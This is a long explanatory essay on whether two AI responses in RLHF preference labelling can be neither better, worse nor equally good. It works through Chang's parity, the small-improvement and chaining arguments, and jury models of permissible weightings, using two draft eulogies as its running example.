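# When neither of two AI responses is better: incomparability, parity and partial orders in preference labelling

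## What does a preference label say, and what would it mean for neither response to be better?

In preference labelling, a rater reads a user's request and two answers written by an AI assistant, then marks the better one. Developers use many of these labels to estimate which kinds of answer people favour, and train the assistant to produce more of them. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

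Preference labelling assumes that, for any two responses, either one is better or they are equally good. Decision theorists have questioned this kind of assumption since the 1950s, and philosophers have challenged it with examples from careers, poetry and moral dilemmas. If they are right, then for some pairs neither response is better and the two are not equally good either, so a rater who must pick the better one has no correct choice.

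### From a rater's choice to a trained assistant

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the technique into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect preferences and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a request and a response and returns a single number. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

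One reason to ask for comparisons is that judging is easier than writing. A person can often tell which of two speeches is better without being able to write either. The other reason is that many requests have no correct answer to check against. A computer can verify a sum or run a program, and much training now relies on such checks, but it cannot verify a condolence letter. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert introduces preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer. He begins by showing two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different AI models, and asking which is better.

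A response pair is two answers to the same request, shown side by side for comparison. Interfaces differ in how much they let a rater say about a pair. The public leaderboard LMArena has used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. For its early Claude models, Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so every rater had to favor one response. A forced-choice label is a rater's choice of one response as better when the interface allows no other answer.

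According to Lambert, each judgement is usually reduced to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response before training, whatever scale the rater used, so most of the finer detail is lost. Meta kept the strength of preference as an extra term when it trained Llama 2, but dropped the term for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists among the field's presumptions that pairwise preferences can serve as a basis of human values. The September 2026 version of Lambert's book still lists as an open question whether pairwise choices capture preferences in the intended form.

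### One number per response

To get from choices to scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A and r(B) for the score of response B, both for the same request. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the chance that a rater chooses A:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

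The chance of choosing a response depends only on the difference between its score and the other response's score. Equal scores give even odds. A gap of one in A's favour gives A about a 73 per cent chance, a gap of two gives it about 88 per cent, and no finite gap makes the choice certain. Nobody observes the scores directly, so training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices across all the labelled pairs as probable as possible. This pushes the score of each chosen response up relative to the rejected one.

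A reward model gives each response a single number as its score, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. The model therefore ranks or ties every pair of responses, and when scores are computed to many decimal places, it nearly always ranks them. This builds in completeness, the assumption that of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. It also builds in transitivity, the principle that if one option is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Both properties follow from the decision to give each response one score, whether or not the raters' choices have them.

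*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) argues that any single reward function that scores every option presupposes completeness, so a system that only maximises that function cannot register a pair for which completeness fails. The traditional justification for such a function is von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that one utility function can represent all of a person's preferences if they satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Lambert thinks that RLHF relies on this theorem and that real preferences satisfy essentially none of its conditions. They change during and after labelling, depend on framing and context, sometimes form cycles, and have many dimensions, which the reward model reduces to one.

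This is a strong argument against applying the theorem to raters, but a weaker one against completeness in particular. Preferences that drift may still be complete at every moment, and cyclic preferences violate transitivity rather than completeness. The point about many dimensions comes closest to challenging completeness, but having several dimensions is not enough by itself to leave a pair unranked.

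### A eulogy in two drafts

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a eulogy for her father. Draft A is moving, but it rambles, repeating stories, and one sentence in the middle is confusing. Draft B is well organised but flat. A rater comparing the two hesitates over which is better.

A third draft, A+, is draft A with the muddled sentence fixed and nothing else changed, which makes it slightly better than A. If A and B are equally good, A+ must also be better than B, because "equally good" means exactly tied, so any improvement to one of the two makes it the better one. Under the small-improvement test, if A+ is still not better than B, then A and B were not equally good.

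All of this assumes that the rater knows in what respect she is comparing the drafts. This respect is the criterion, which philosophers call the covering consideration. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, holds that a comparison without one is an incomplete thought. A stick can be greater than a billiard ball in length or in mass, but it can't simply be greater. Likewise, one draft can only be better than another in some respect, even if the speaker doesn't say which.

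In labelling work, the criterion should come from the guidelines, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. The public rarely sees these guidelines, but OpenAI released a set for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It includes instructions for ranking responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The eulogy example uses overall usefulness to the user as its criterion.

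A criterion that broad covers many merits. In her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays, Chang imagines a judge who awards first prize in a piano competition to Anastice over Beatrice. The prize is for musical talent, so Beatrice will rightly protest if the judge cites Anastice's looks, her reputation, or the fact that she played the judge's favourite Chopin. Delightful phrasing is a better reason because it contributes to musical talent, but a pianist can have better phrasing without being more talented overall. A rater who chooses draft A "because it is warmer" gives the same kind of reason. Warmth contributes to the usefulness of a eulogy, but so does order, which B has and A lacks.

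So two responses can be impossible to rank on one criterion and easy to rank on another. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang, 2013) gives the example of two paintings that are incomparable in beauty, though one would fetch more at auction. Similarly, draft A is warmer and draft B is better ordered, but neither fact settles which is more useful to the daughter. Chang calls items noncomparable when a criterion does not apply to them at all, as when someone compares the number four with a dream for tastiness. A guideline that had raters compare two nonsense verses for factual accuracy would arguably produce many noncomparable pairs, and the remedy would be to drop the question.

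### Values without a common unit

Warmth and order are probably different kinds of thing, with no common unit for measuring both, but this explains less of the rater's hesitation than it seems to.

Values are incommensurable when they share no common unit of measurement, but they may still be comparable. In Chang's example, even if justice and mercy share no such unit, justice may be better than mercy with respect to promoting a secure and legitimate state, and mercy may be better than justice with respect to being godly. Particular things that embody the two values may be comparable too. A state policy of proportional punishment does more for the state's political legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a parking ticket, and one can see this without measuring justice and mercy in a common unit.

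The eulogy works the same way. Draft A is plainly more useful than a third draft that consists of the father's dates and two tidy sentences of cliché, even though we still have no unit for warmth or order. The difference in kind between warmth and order is present in this comparison too, so it cannot by itself be what makes A and B hard to rank. Wang makes the same argument with fruit. A shopper may be exactly indifferent between a basket of three apples and four oranges and a basket of one apple and seven oranges, or may be unable to rank the two at all. Apples and oranges differ in kind in both cases, and which case holds depends on the shopper's preferences between the baskets. Having many dimensions therefore does not by itself refute completeness.

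The inference does hold in the other direction. If two options are incomparable, they have no common unit, because we could use that unit to compare them.

To define incomparability, Chang distinguishes between positive and negative relations. "A is better than B" describes how the two stand to each other, whereas "A is not better than B" only rules out one relation. Two options are incomparable when no positive relation of comparison holds between them on the criterion in question. A pair of responses is unranked when it is not true that one is better or that they are equally good, and incomparability is one possible explanation. Some philosophers hold that the two responses can instead be "on a par", a fourth positive relation besides better, worse and equally good. Others hold that "better" is vague in these cases, so that it is neither true nor false that one response is better.

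The literature uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" inconsistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* and Wang both call two things "incommensurable" if neither is better and they are not equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz treats the two terms as synonyms, and mathematicians call every unranked pair "incomparable". Chang's definition of "incomparable" has also changed. In 1997 she called two items incomparable if it was "not true" that any positive relation held between them, which left room for vagueness; the later handbook chapter requires it to be false that any does.

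### Why a rater might hesitate over A and B

The rater's hesitation has four possible explanations. She may lack knowledge that would show one draft to be better. The drafts may be exactly tied. They may be unranked. Or the criterion may be unclear, so she does not know which question to answer. If the interface forces a choice, the training data will contain one chosen and one rejected draft in all four cases, with no record of why she hesitated.

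The explanation most people think of first is that the rater lacks information. Perhaps the chapel allows three minutes and draft A takes six, or the daughter wants the mourners to laugh. A rater who knew this might find the choice easy. Some philosophers think every apparent failure of ranking is of this sort. Chang cites Donald Regan for the view that one of the three ordinary relations always holds, although it is sometimes hard to know which.

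Wang resists this with a case from Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Even if the student knew exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him, the choice would still seem hard. Likewise, the rater may still hesitate after being told the time limit, the audience and the daughter's wishes. This isn't a proof, because a follower of Regan can answer that the rater is still missing one fact, how much warmth matters relative to order. Wang rejects that answer without arguing against it. But even if there is such a fact, no vendor of labelled data knows how to supply it, so better information removes this kind of hesitation only where someone can get that information.

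An exact tie is different, because more knowledge would only confirm it. Two drafts that differ by a single comma may be tied, but an exact tie between texts as different as A and B would be quite a coincidence. If they were tied, the repaired sentence in A+ would make it better than B. A guideline could include a tie-breaking rule, but it would only determine which response the rater picks, and the tied drafts would still be equally good.

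If the pair is unranked, the rater still hesitates even when she knows everything relevant about the drafts and understands that she is to judge overall usefulness, because it is not true that A is better, that B is better, or that they are equally good. Her hesitation is not a mistake, and a guideline could help her only by changing the criterion.

A clearer guideline can, however, fix an unclear criterion. If raters are told only to pick the "better" draft, one may judge by what will move the mourners and another by what a grieving daughter can read aloud without losing her place. They may label the pair in opposite ways and both be right by the criterion they used. Once the lab states the criterion, that disagreement goes away, and so does the hesitation of a rater who was unsure which criterion to use.

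However, a new criterion can make a decision easier by replacing it with a different decision. Chang's *Introduction* gives an example in which you want the more pleasurable evening and must choose between a Hitchcock thriller and a concert of Bach played on wine glasses. You have no idea how much you will like the concert, so you choose by novelty instead. A lab can change its raters' decision in the same way without noticing. If it adds the rule "when in doubt, prefer the better organised response", it will collect quick and consistent labels in favour of draft B, but those labels will be about organisation.

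## How could two responses be neither better, worse nor equally good?

The small-improvement test comes from an argument that philosophers usually illustrate with careers. In Joseph Raz's example, from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), a person must choose between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that judgement seems wrong.

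Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument. Her own example has a philosopher in place of the clarinettist, and the improvement is a rise in salary. With goodness as a career as the criterion, it runs:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical career.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the same career without it.
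3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is not better than the philosophical career.
4. So the two original careers are not equally good either, and none of the three ordinary relations holds between them.

The eulogy drafts, with A+ as the repaired version of A, fit the same form:

1. Draft A is neither better nor worse than draft B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good either, and the pair is unranked.

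The idea predates Raz's use of it. According to Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017), Leonard Savage used something close to it in 1954 to tell preference from indifference, without concluding that any options were impossible to rank. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. In Ronald de Sousa's 1974 version, a woman seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. If she really were, she would prefer $1,500 to her virtue, but she doesn't. Messerli and Reuter have since found in experiments that people make such judgements.

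### The role of transitivity

The three premises do not yield the conclusion by themselves. If A and B were equally good, A+ would have to beat B, contrary to premise 3, but only given this rule:

if A+ > A and A = B, then A+ > B

Here ">" means "better than" and "=" means "equally good". The rule is transitivity applied across an equality. *Hard Choices* states it as a principle of substitution, under which either of two things that are equally good on a criterion can replace the other in any comparison on that criterion. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) prove in *Small amendment arguments* that the inference is valid exactly when the three options obey the rule.

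They also show that the change to A need not be an improvement. We could add a second muddled sentence to A to get a worse response, A−. If B is not better than A−, then A and B were not equally good. We could also swap two anecdotes in A so that the new draft is exactly as good as the old one. If the new draft is better or worse than B, then A and B were again not equally good. Each variant relies on a different form of transitivity.

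Raleigh (2023), in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, objects that one can use the same premises to argue against transitivity instead. If we assume completeness, A and B must be equally good, since neither is better. But A+ is better than A and not better than B, so transitivity across equality fails. The premises are consistent with a complete ranking in which A+ is better than A and B is exactly as good as each. So they show only that completeness and transitivity cannot both hold, and we need a further reason to decide which to give up. Raleigh leans weakly towards keeping transitivity, and quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory.

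This dispute is partly about what "equally good" means. If it means exactly tied, then B cannot tie with both A and A+, so a defender of completeness has to reject one of the premises.

A reward model that gives each response a single score r cannot match all three judgements, whichever principle one gives up. Premise 1 requires r(A) = r(B) and premise 2 requires r(A+) > r(A), so r(A+) > r(B), which contradicts premise 3.

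### Perhaps the rater just cannot tell

Premise 2 is the easiest to accept, because A+ differs from A only by a repair. But the repair must make the response better on the criterion being used. *Hard Choices* warns against "improvements" such as a dollar or a beach holiday that may have no bearing on the comparison. For example, a prettier font would be a poor test for a eulogy that the daughter will read aloud.

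Premises 1 and 3 are easier to doubt. Regan argued against Raz in 1989 that a fully rational person would never be justified in making all these judgements together, and should judge only that she is uncertain. Chang takes the objection seriously. The premises are most plausible for things that differ greatly, which are also the hardest to compare correctly.

Her answer starts with a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. The coffee is sharp and pungent, and the tea is warm and fragrant. You might judge that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea but still not better than the coffee. You have tasted the coffee and the original tea, and you are the best authority on your own taste. A follower of Regan would have to say that one of them tastes better to you, or that they taste exactly equally good, and that you can't find out which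 of these is true.

Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that the memory of the coffee may fade before you get to the tea, as had happened to him with whiskies. She replies that the example could use two dresses instead, which you can see at the same time. *Hard Choices* deals with another source of error, an improvement too slight to notice. If one dollop of whipped cream doesn't definitely improve the apple pie, you can add a second and some cinnamon, then compare the pie with the lemon sorbet again. Andreou's *Incomparability and the Huge-Improvement Arguments* (2021) explores versions in which the improvement is huge.

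A rater has the coffee drinker's special authority when she says which draft she likes more, but not when she judges which would be more useful to an unknown user, such as the daughter. Even the daughter has only some of that authority, because she knows which draft moves her but not how it will sound to the other mourners. Chang concedes that a sceptic could accept the argument for coffee and tea and still reject it for careers, lives and just distributions. The same sceptic could reject it for most response pairs.

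A closer match is Chang's appointments committee, which must compare two philosophers, Aye and Bea. Because future promise is hard to predict, the members agree to compare only the talent shown in the philosophers' writings so far. They read everything, argue about it, consult opinion from around the world and conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang thinks that such care gives them positive evidence that neither is better, not just a lack of evidence that one is. Anyone who says they are wrong should explain why careful people so often make the same mistake.

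A rater rarely has evidence of that quality. She has the request and two drafts, and she may find neither draft better only because nothing in them favours one, so her hesitation is weak evidence for premise 1. A verdict from several raters who had discussed the pair at length would be stronger evidence. A lab could also narrow the question, as the committee did, by asking which draft better serves the request as written, leaving out facts about the funeral that nobody can know.

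*Hard Choices* also argues from "practical certainty", which means being sure enough to act. You can be sure enough that you turned off the kitchen lights to go on to work, but you would need far more confidence that you hadn't left a baby in the car. Chang thinks people can likewise be practically certain that neither of two options is better and that they are not equally good. This may justify a rater in acting on her judgement, but it does little to answer Regan, because the rater can be sure enough to act and still be wrong about how the drafts compare.

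Chang's last reply relies on a long series of versions of draft A, rather than on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. Each version has one more tiny repair than the one before. The worst is garbled and plainly worse than B, and the best is polished and plainly better than B. Suppose that one or two tiny repairs can never take a draft from worse than B to better than B. Then at least one version is neither better nor worse than B, since otherwise a single repair would have made the switch. That version can't be exactly tied with B either. If it were, the next version up would be better than B and the next one down would be worse, so two tiny repairs would have made the switch, contrary to the assumption.

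A follower of Regan will say that one or two repairs do make the switch somewhere, and that nobody can tell where. That position is consistent, but it requires a hidden tipping point in a eulogy's usefulness, fixed to within a repair or two, and it is hard to see what would put it in one place rather than another. The reply to Regan, however, resembles the puzzle in which removing one hair never makes a man bald, so some philosophers suspect that it depends on the vagueness of "better".

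### Do the reasons for the premises conflict?

Gustafsson and Espinoza raised a different problem in 2010. The argument works only if we can believe all its premises together. Gustafsson's 2009 thesis, *Essays on value, preference and freedom*, says that there may be reasons to believe each premise, but because these reasons conflict, they give us no reason to believe all the premises together.

This version of the argument is about rational preference. Its core premises are that a rational person can have the preferences described in 1 to 3, and that rational preferences are transitive across indifference.

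The usual argument for transitivity shows how the reasons for these two premises can conflict. It relies on money pumps, which are series of trades that are each acceptable to the person making them but together leave her worse off by her own standards. Someone who prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between either of them and B, may swap A+ for B, then B for A, and end up with a draft she likes less than the one she started with. If such losses are our reason for accepting transitivity, they are also a reason to think that a rational person would not have these preferences.

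Raleigh reports one reply, made elsewhere by Gustafsson himself, that gaps in a person's preferences at most permit her to make the losing trades, whereas money-pump arguments for transitivity are meant to show that someone with intransitive preferences must make them. This weakens the conflict. But Raleigh adds that those arguments assume completeness, so they are of little use to someone who wants to keep transitivity and give up completeness. In *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011), Erik Carlson replies directly to Gustafsson and Espinoza and claims that modifying one of the two main premises avoids the conflict.

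The objection is also weaker when the argument is about which response is better, because transitivity can then be defended without appealing to trades. John Broome, for instance, has argued that the way we use comparative words supports transitivity but not completeness. If he is right, that reason for transitivity does not count against premises 1 to 3. But Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl defend completeness on linguistic grounds, so the evidence from language is disputed.

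### If the criterion changes between comparisons

The argument also fails if the rater answers different questions in different comparisons. Suppose she could score feeling and order out of ten and add the scores. One column below gives feeling and order equal weight, and the other gives order double weight.

| Draft | Feeling | Order | Total, equal weights | Total, order counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
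| A | 8 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| A+ | 8 | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 12 | 20 |

When she compares A with B, she attends to how moving A is, gives feeling as much weight as order, and judges the drafts equally good. Seeing the repair that turns A into A+ then draws her attention to structure, so when she compares A+ with B, she gives order twice as much weight as feeling and denies that A+ is better. She has now accepted all three premises. Yet if either set of weights is held fixed, one draft in every pair is better or the two are exactly tied, so the apparent gap comes entirely from the change of weights.

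Stephen Schiffer and Richard Warner raised a related objection to Chang's argument. The extra $1,000 may make the legal career better only as a *legal* career, in which case premise 2 uses a narrower criterion than the other two premises. Chang replies by applying the argument to two legal careers, one in public interest law and one in corporate law. A small raise in the first still need not make it the better legal career. Similarly, if the repair makes A better only as an *emotional* eulogy, A can be compared with another emotional draft that is moving in a different way.

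Chang's general remedy is to hold the criterion fixed throughout. This is hard to do with response pairs, because Chang allows that a criterion may be just a list of relevant considerations. If a guideline lists warmth and order without weighing them, a rater can change how she weighs them while the guideline stays the same. A lab could show the rater all three drafts at once and ask whether she stands by all three judgements. If she withdraws one, a change of weights probably explains the pattern. But if the guideline permits both sets of weights, she broke no rule by changing them, and A and B tie under only one of the two sets.

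On a more radical version of this objection, the change is not a mistake. Larry Temkin argues that how good something is can depend on what we compare it with, and that "better than" may then not be transitive. In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield gives the example of a fine meal, whose value might depend partly on which other meals were possible, but denies that this would undermine transitivity. The idea seems implausible for assistants anyway. The daughter will read out one eulogy, and its usefulness to her does not depend on which other draft a rater saw beside it.

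### What a sound argument would prove

If the premises are true of A and B on a single criterion, and transitivity holds, then neither draft is better and they are not equally good. One such pair is enough to refute completeness, but we can't infer from it how common such pairs are among the responses that raters see.

If its premises are true, the argument rules out "better", "worse" and "equally good" for drafts A and B, but leaves open what relation, if any, holds between them. To conclude that they are incomparable, we must also assume what Chang calls the Trichotomy Thesis, that if two things are comparable at all, one is better or they are equally good. She rejects it and holds that some unranked pairs are on a par. Philosophers who attribute such cases to vagueness would not grant the premises as they stand, since they think it may be indeterminate whether A+ is better than B.

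## Is there a fourth relation between responses, called parity?

Chang rejects the Trichotomy Thesis because she thinks things like drafts A and B can be on a par, and so comparable, even though neither is better and they are not equally good.

Parity sounds like a contradiction to anyone who defines "comparable" as "better, worse or equally good". Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2016), answers with a story about a community who believe that one fish can only be better or worse than another, and who call all other pairs incomparable. A visitor asks them to consider a fish and its exact duplicate, which seem comparable although neither is better. We can understand this as a real disagreement, in which the community has overlooked the relation "equally good", and not just as a difference in how two groups use a word. If so, the meaning of "comparable"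 does not fix how many relations there are, and we may have overlooked one too.

Chang explains the extra relation in terms of the difference in value between two things, which may or may not favour one of them and may or may not be greater than zero. *Hard Choices* sorts the relations in the same way.

| How A and B relate | Does the difference favour one draft? | Is it greater than zero? |
|---|---|---|
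| One is better | Yes | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |
| Incomparable | There is no difference, not even a zero one | – |

Draft A does not differ from a photocopy of itself. Drafts A and B do differ, since one is useful for its warmth and the other for its order, but the difference favours neither. Parity requires such a difference, so nothing is on a par with itself. Parity is also not transitive, since A may be on a par with B, and B with the repaired draft A+, even though A+ is better than A.

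A sceptic will suspect that "greater than zero" only describes how different the drafts are, and that they can't be compared in usefulness. To answer this, Chang needs an independent argument that such things are comparable.

### The chaining argument

Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that they were not equally creative. Chang introduces Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor who is plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. It is hard to believe that making Talentlessi slightly better in one respect could make him impossible to compare with Mozart. A series of such small changes would eventually turn Talentlessi into Michelangelo. If none of these changes destroys comparability, Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too.

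The same construction works for the eulogies, with a draft P that tells the same stories as A in the same rambling order, but so woodenly that it would move nobody.

1. P is worse than B, so P and B are comparable.
2. Making one sentence slightly warmer cannot turn a draft that is comparable with B into one that is not.
3. A series of such repairs leads from P to A.
4. So A and B are comparable.
5. By the small-improvement argument, neither is better and they are not equally good.
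6. So they stand in a fourth relation.

Chang does not assume that comparability is transitive. If she did, she would not need the repairs, because A is comparable with P and P with B, so A would be comparable with B. She also does not assume that each repair makes the draft better overall, since too much of a good quality can make a draft worse.

Chang needs a chain in which no new merit appears. Her example of how one could appear is a lawyer whose salary rises in small steps from $82,000 to $515,600. At some point the lawyer joins the upper class, and if that matters to the comparison, the later careers have a merit that the earlier ones lack. Chang suggests that we can sometimes repair such a chain by giving the earlier careers a little of the new merit too. But she needs only one chain without this problem, and the chain from P to A seems to be one, provided P has at least a little of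 the feeling that A has a lot of.

### Can one repair make two drafts incomparable?

The weak point is step 2, and Chang describes a case where the principle behind it fails. Suppose we cannot weigh one person's well-being against another's, so one situation is better than another only if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Situation one gives you 10 and me 9, and situation two gives you 9 and me 10. Under this rule, the two situations are incomparable. If your 9 in situation two rises to 10, that situation becomes better than situation one. This small change makes the pair comparable, and undoing it would make them incomparable again.

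A guideline could do the same to the eulogies. Suppose that under it, raters call one draft better than another only if it is at least as good in both feeling and order, and better in one of them. As before, A scores 8 for feeling and 4 for order, and B scores 4 and 8. P scores 1 and 4, and each repair adds a point for feeling. The repaired drafts remain worse than B until their score for feeling reaches 5. That draft is more moving than B but less orderly, so a single repair has changed the draft from worse than B to incomparable with it.

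Chang therefore restricts her principle to comparisons in which we balance merits against each other. Comparisons of overall usefulness seem to be of this kind, because a large gain in warmth can make up for a small loss of order. But a lab that wrote the no-trade-off rule into its guideline would create incomparable pairs, and the chaining argument would not apply to them.

Even where merits do trade off, step 2 resembles the key premise of a sorites, such as the puzzle about removing hairs until a man is bald. Philosophers usually explain the puzzle by saying that "bald" is vague. Some men are borderline cases, so we cannot point to any one hair that made the difference. A critic can say that "comparable with B" is vague in the same way. P is clearly comparable with B and A clearly is not, but for some drafts in between it is indeterminate whether they are comparable with B. Andersson and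 Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), list Boot, Elson and Andersson himself among those who have questioned whether the chaining argument is sound.

Chang admits that her argument has the form of a sorites, but so do some good arguments. For example, zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number always gives another, so every number in the series is a natural number. Whether her argument works depends on whether "comparable" is vague, and she offers a reason to think it isn't. Vague words such as "bald" and "red" apply in degrees, whereas two things are either comparable or not. She doesn't claim that this is decisive, and it probably isn't, because death doesn't come in degrees either, yet there may be no exact moment at which a person dies.

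Chang puts more weight on how people settle hard cases. Suppose Herbert is borderline bald and you have to sort him as "bald" or "not bald". You could flip a coin, and you wouldn't really disagree with someone who sorted him the other way. Two people who sort Mozart and Michelangelo differently do disagree, and each can give arguments. She concludes that such pairs are not borderline cases of "better", and very plausibly not borderline cases of "comparable" either.

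This may well be right about Mozart and Michelangelo, but it doesn't rescue step 2. A sorites runs from one clear case to another, with borderline cases in between. A man who has lost his last hair, for example, is clearly bald. So a critic can agree that A and B are not a borderline case and still say that the chain includes drafts for which it is indeterminate whether they are worse than B. John Broome attributes all such hard comparisons to vagueness, so he would count A and B as a borderline case too.

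Chang also asks how a tiny change could remove a difference in value without leaving even a zero difference. But her own account needs a transition in the same place. P is worse than B and A is not, so somewhere along the chain the drafts stop being worse than B, either at a single repair or over a range of repairs with no sharp boundary. Chang thinks the drafts are then on a par with B, while her critics think no relation holds between them, and the small size of the repairs doesn't show who is right.

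The chain is still awkward for the critics. As in the earlier series of repairs, A lies between drafts that are worse than B and drafts that are better than B, yet on the critics' view A and B can't be compared at all. The no-trade-off rule shows that this isn't contradictory, but it needs explaining when the criterion allows trade-offs.

### Parity as a divided jury

In 2004, Joshua Gert proposed a different way to understand parity. He reads a comparison of value as a claim about which preferences are required and which are merely permitted. One response is better than another if you ought to prefer it, and the two are equally good if you ought to be indifferent. They are on a par if you may prefer either.

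Permissible preferences can differ because a criterion often fixes no exchange rate between merits. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, start from the weightings that the criterion allows. Each admissible weighting ranks all the options, and that ranking is a permissible set of preferences. They compare each ranking to a member of a jury. If every juror ranks A above B, A is better. If the jurors disagree, the pair is unranked. (Like Wang, Hájek and Rabinowicz call such a pair "incommensurable".)

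Suppose the criterion permits five weightings of the eulogies, each giving between 30 and 70 per cent of the weight to feeling and the rest to order. The draft in the last row, which has the father's dates and two tidy, clichéd sentences, scores 2 for feeling and 6 for order.

| Draft | 30% feeling | 40% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| A+ | 5.9 | 6.2 | 6.35 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
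| B | 6.8 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Cliché | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

Two jurors prefer A to B and three prefer B. All five prefer A+ to A, so A+ is better than A, but only three prefer A+ to B. All three premises of the small-improvement argument are therefore true, and no juror has changed her weights. All five also rank the cliché draft below both A and B, although it is more orderly than A.

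Gert's own model gave each item an interval of permissible strengths of preference. Rabinowicz, in *Value Relations* (2008), found the basic idea attractive but the intervals inadequate, and replaced them with a set of permissible rankings. In the table, no juror prefers A to A+, but the intervals leave this out. A's scores run from 5.2 to 6.8 and A+'s from 5.9 to 7.1, so someone who saw only these overlapping intervals could think it permissible to prefer A to A+. Chang also rejects the interval model, and in *Parity, interval value, and choice* (2005) gives a proof that it is incompatible with parity.

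In the jury model, parity also comes in degrees. Hájek and Rabinowicz ask who was the greater genius, Einstein or Bach, and expect no ranking. Favouring Einstein becomes easier if we replace Bach with Chopin and then with Schumann, and with Salieri the answer is clear. Hájek and Rabinowicz call an option "almost better" when nearly all the jurors favour it. They also let some jurors count for more, because some weightings are more reasonable than others.

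This is another way to explain the chain from P to A. With the weightings in the table, every juror prefers B until the repaired draft scores 6 for feeling. At that point the juror who gives feeling 70 per cent switches to the draft, and at 7 the juror who gives it 60 per cent does the same. So one repair ends B's unanimous lead, but it changes only one vote in five. That may be why no single repair seems to matter much.

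"Almost better" behaves oddly over a series, however. Imagine four drafts, each with more stories than the one before and a little harder to follow. Every juror welcomes more stories, except at the step where she thinks the eulogy becomes too confusing to read aloud, and no number of extra stories makes up for that. The jurors place this step differently, and rank the drafts as follows, best first:

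- Juror one: 3, 2, 1, 4
- Juror two: 2, 1, 4, 3
- Juror three: 1, 4, 3, 2

Two of the three jurors prefer draft 2 to draft 1, two prefer 3 to 2, and two prefer 4 to 3. Yet all three prefer draft 1 to draft 4. Hájek and Rabinowicz take this pattern from a classic paradox of majority voting, and show that with a longer series the majorities can be as close to unanimous as you like. With 101 drafts and 100 jurors, 99 jurors can prefer each draft to the one before, while all 100 prefer the first to the last. A lab that kept each revision that was almost better than the draft before it could end up with a worse eulogy than it started with.

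The exact fractions deserve little trust, because nobody has a list of the admissible weightings for a eulogy and a different choice of five would have changed the vote. Hájek and Rabinowicz say that they start from judgements about value and work backwards to the juror weights that fit them best, and that the precise numbers don't matter. The jurors also differ from a team of actual raters, which may include someone whose preference the criterion forbids and may lack anyone who holds some of the preferences it allows.

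It is also doubtful whether the jury gives Chang the relation she wanted, because each juror uses only "better", "worse" and "equally good", and parity is just the name for their disagreement. Chang welcomes the model as the most detailed one that makes room for parity, but notes that it depends on explaining value in terms of fitting attitudes, which one might reject. Hájek and Rabinowicz also treat the choice between admissible weightings as optional within limits, whereas Chang denies that one may settle a hard case by adopting a weighting arbitrarily, because which weighting one ought to adopt is a further question. So if two raters label A and B in opposite ways because they weigh warmth differently, Hájek and Rabinowicz can say that neither has made a mistake, while on Chang's view the raters can still argue about which weighting they ought to adopt.

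### Parfit's imprecise comparability

As a graduate student, Chang hoped that parity would be roughly the same as an idea of her mentor, Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asked whether Proust and Keats must have been exactly equally great writers if neither was greater than the other. He thought that some poets are greater than some novelists, but that such comparisons could not be precise, even in principle. He later called this imprecise comparability, and explained it by saying that very different things do not lie on a common scale. For example, five minutes of ecstasy could not be precisely 7.6 times better than ten hours of amusement. Similarly, A is far more useful than P, but not by any number of units.

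Chang accepts all of this but disagrees with Parfit about how many basic relations there are. In conversation he sometimes listed six: precisely better, worse and equally good, and imprecisely better, worse and equally good. She takes these to be two versions of each of the three familiar relations, though she grants that her evidence for this reading is mostly circumstantial. She argues that equality does not fit this scheme. If one thing is imprecisely better than another, it is still better. But things that are imprecisely equally good are not equally good, because B can be imprecisely equal to both A and A+ and cannot be exactly as good as both. Chang concludes that imprecise equality is a fourth relation, and that "parity" is a less misleading name for it.

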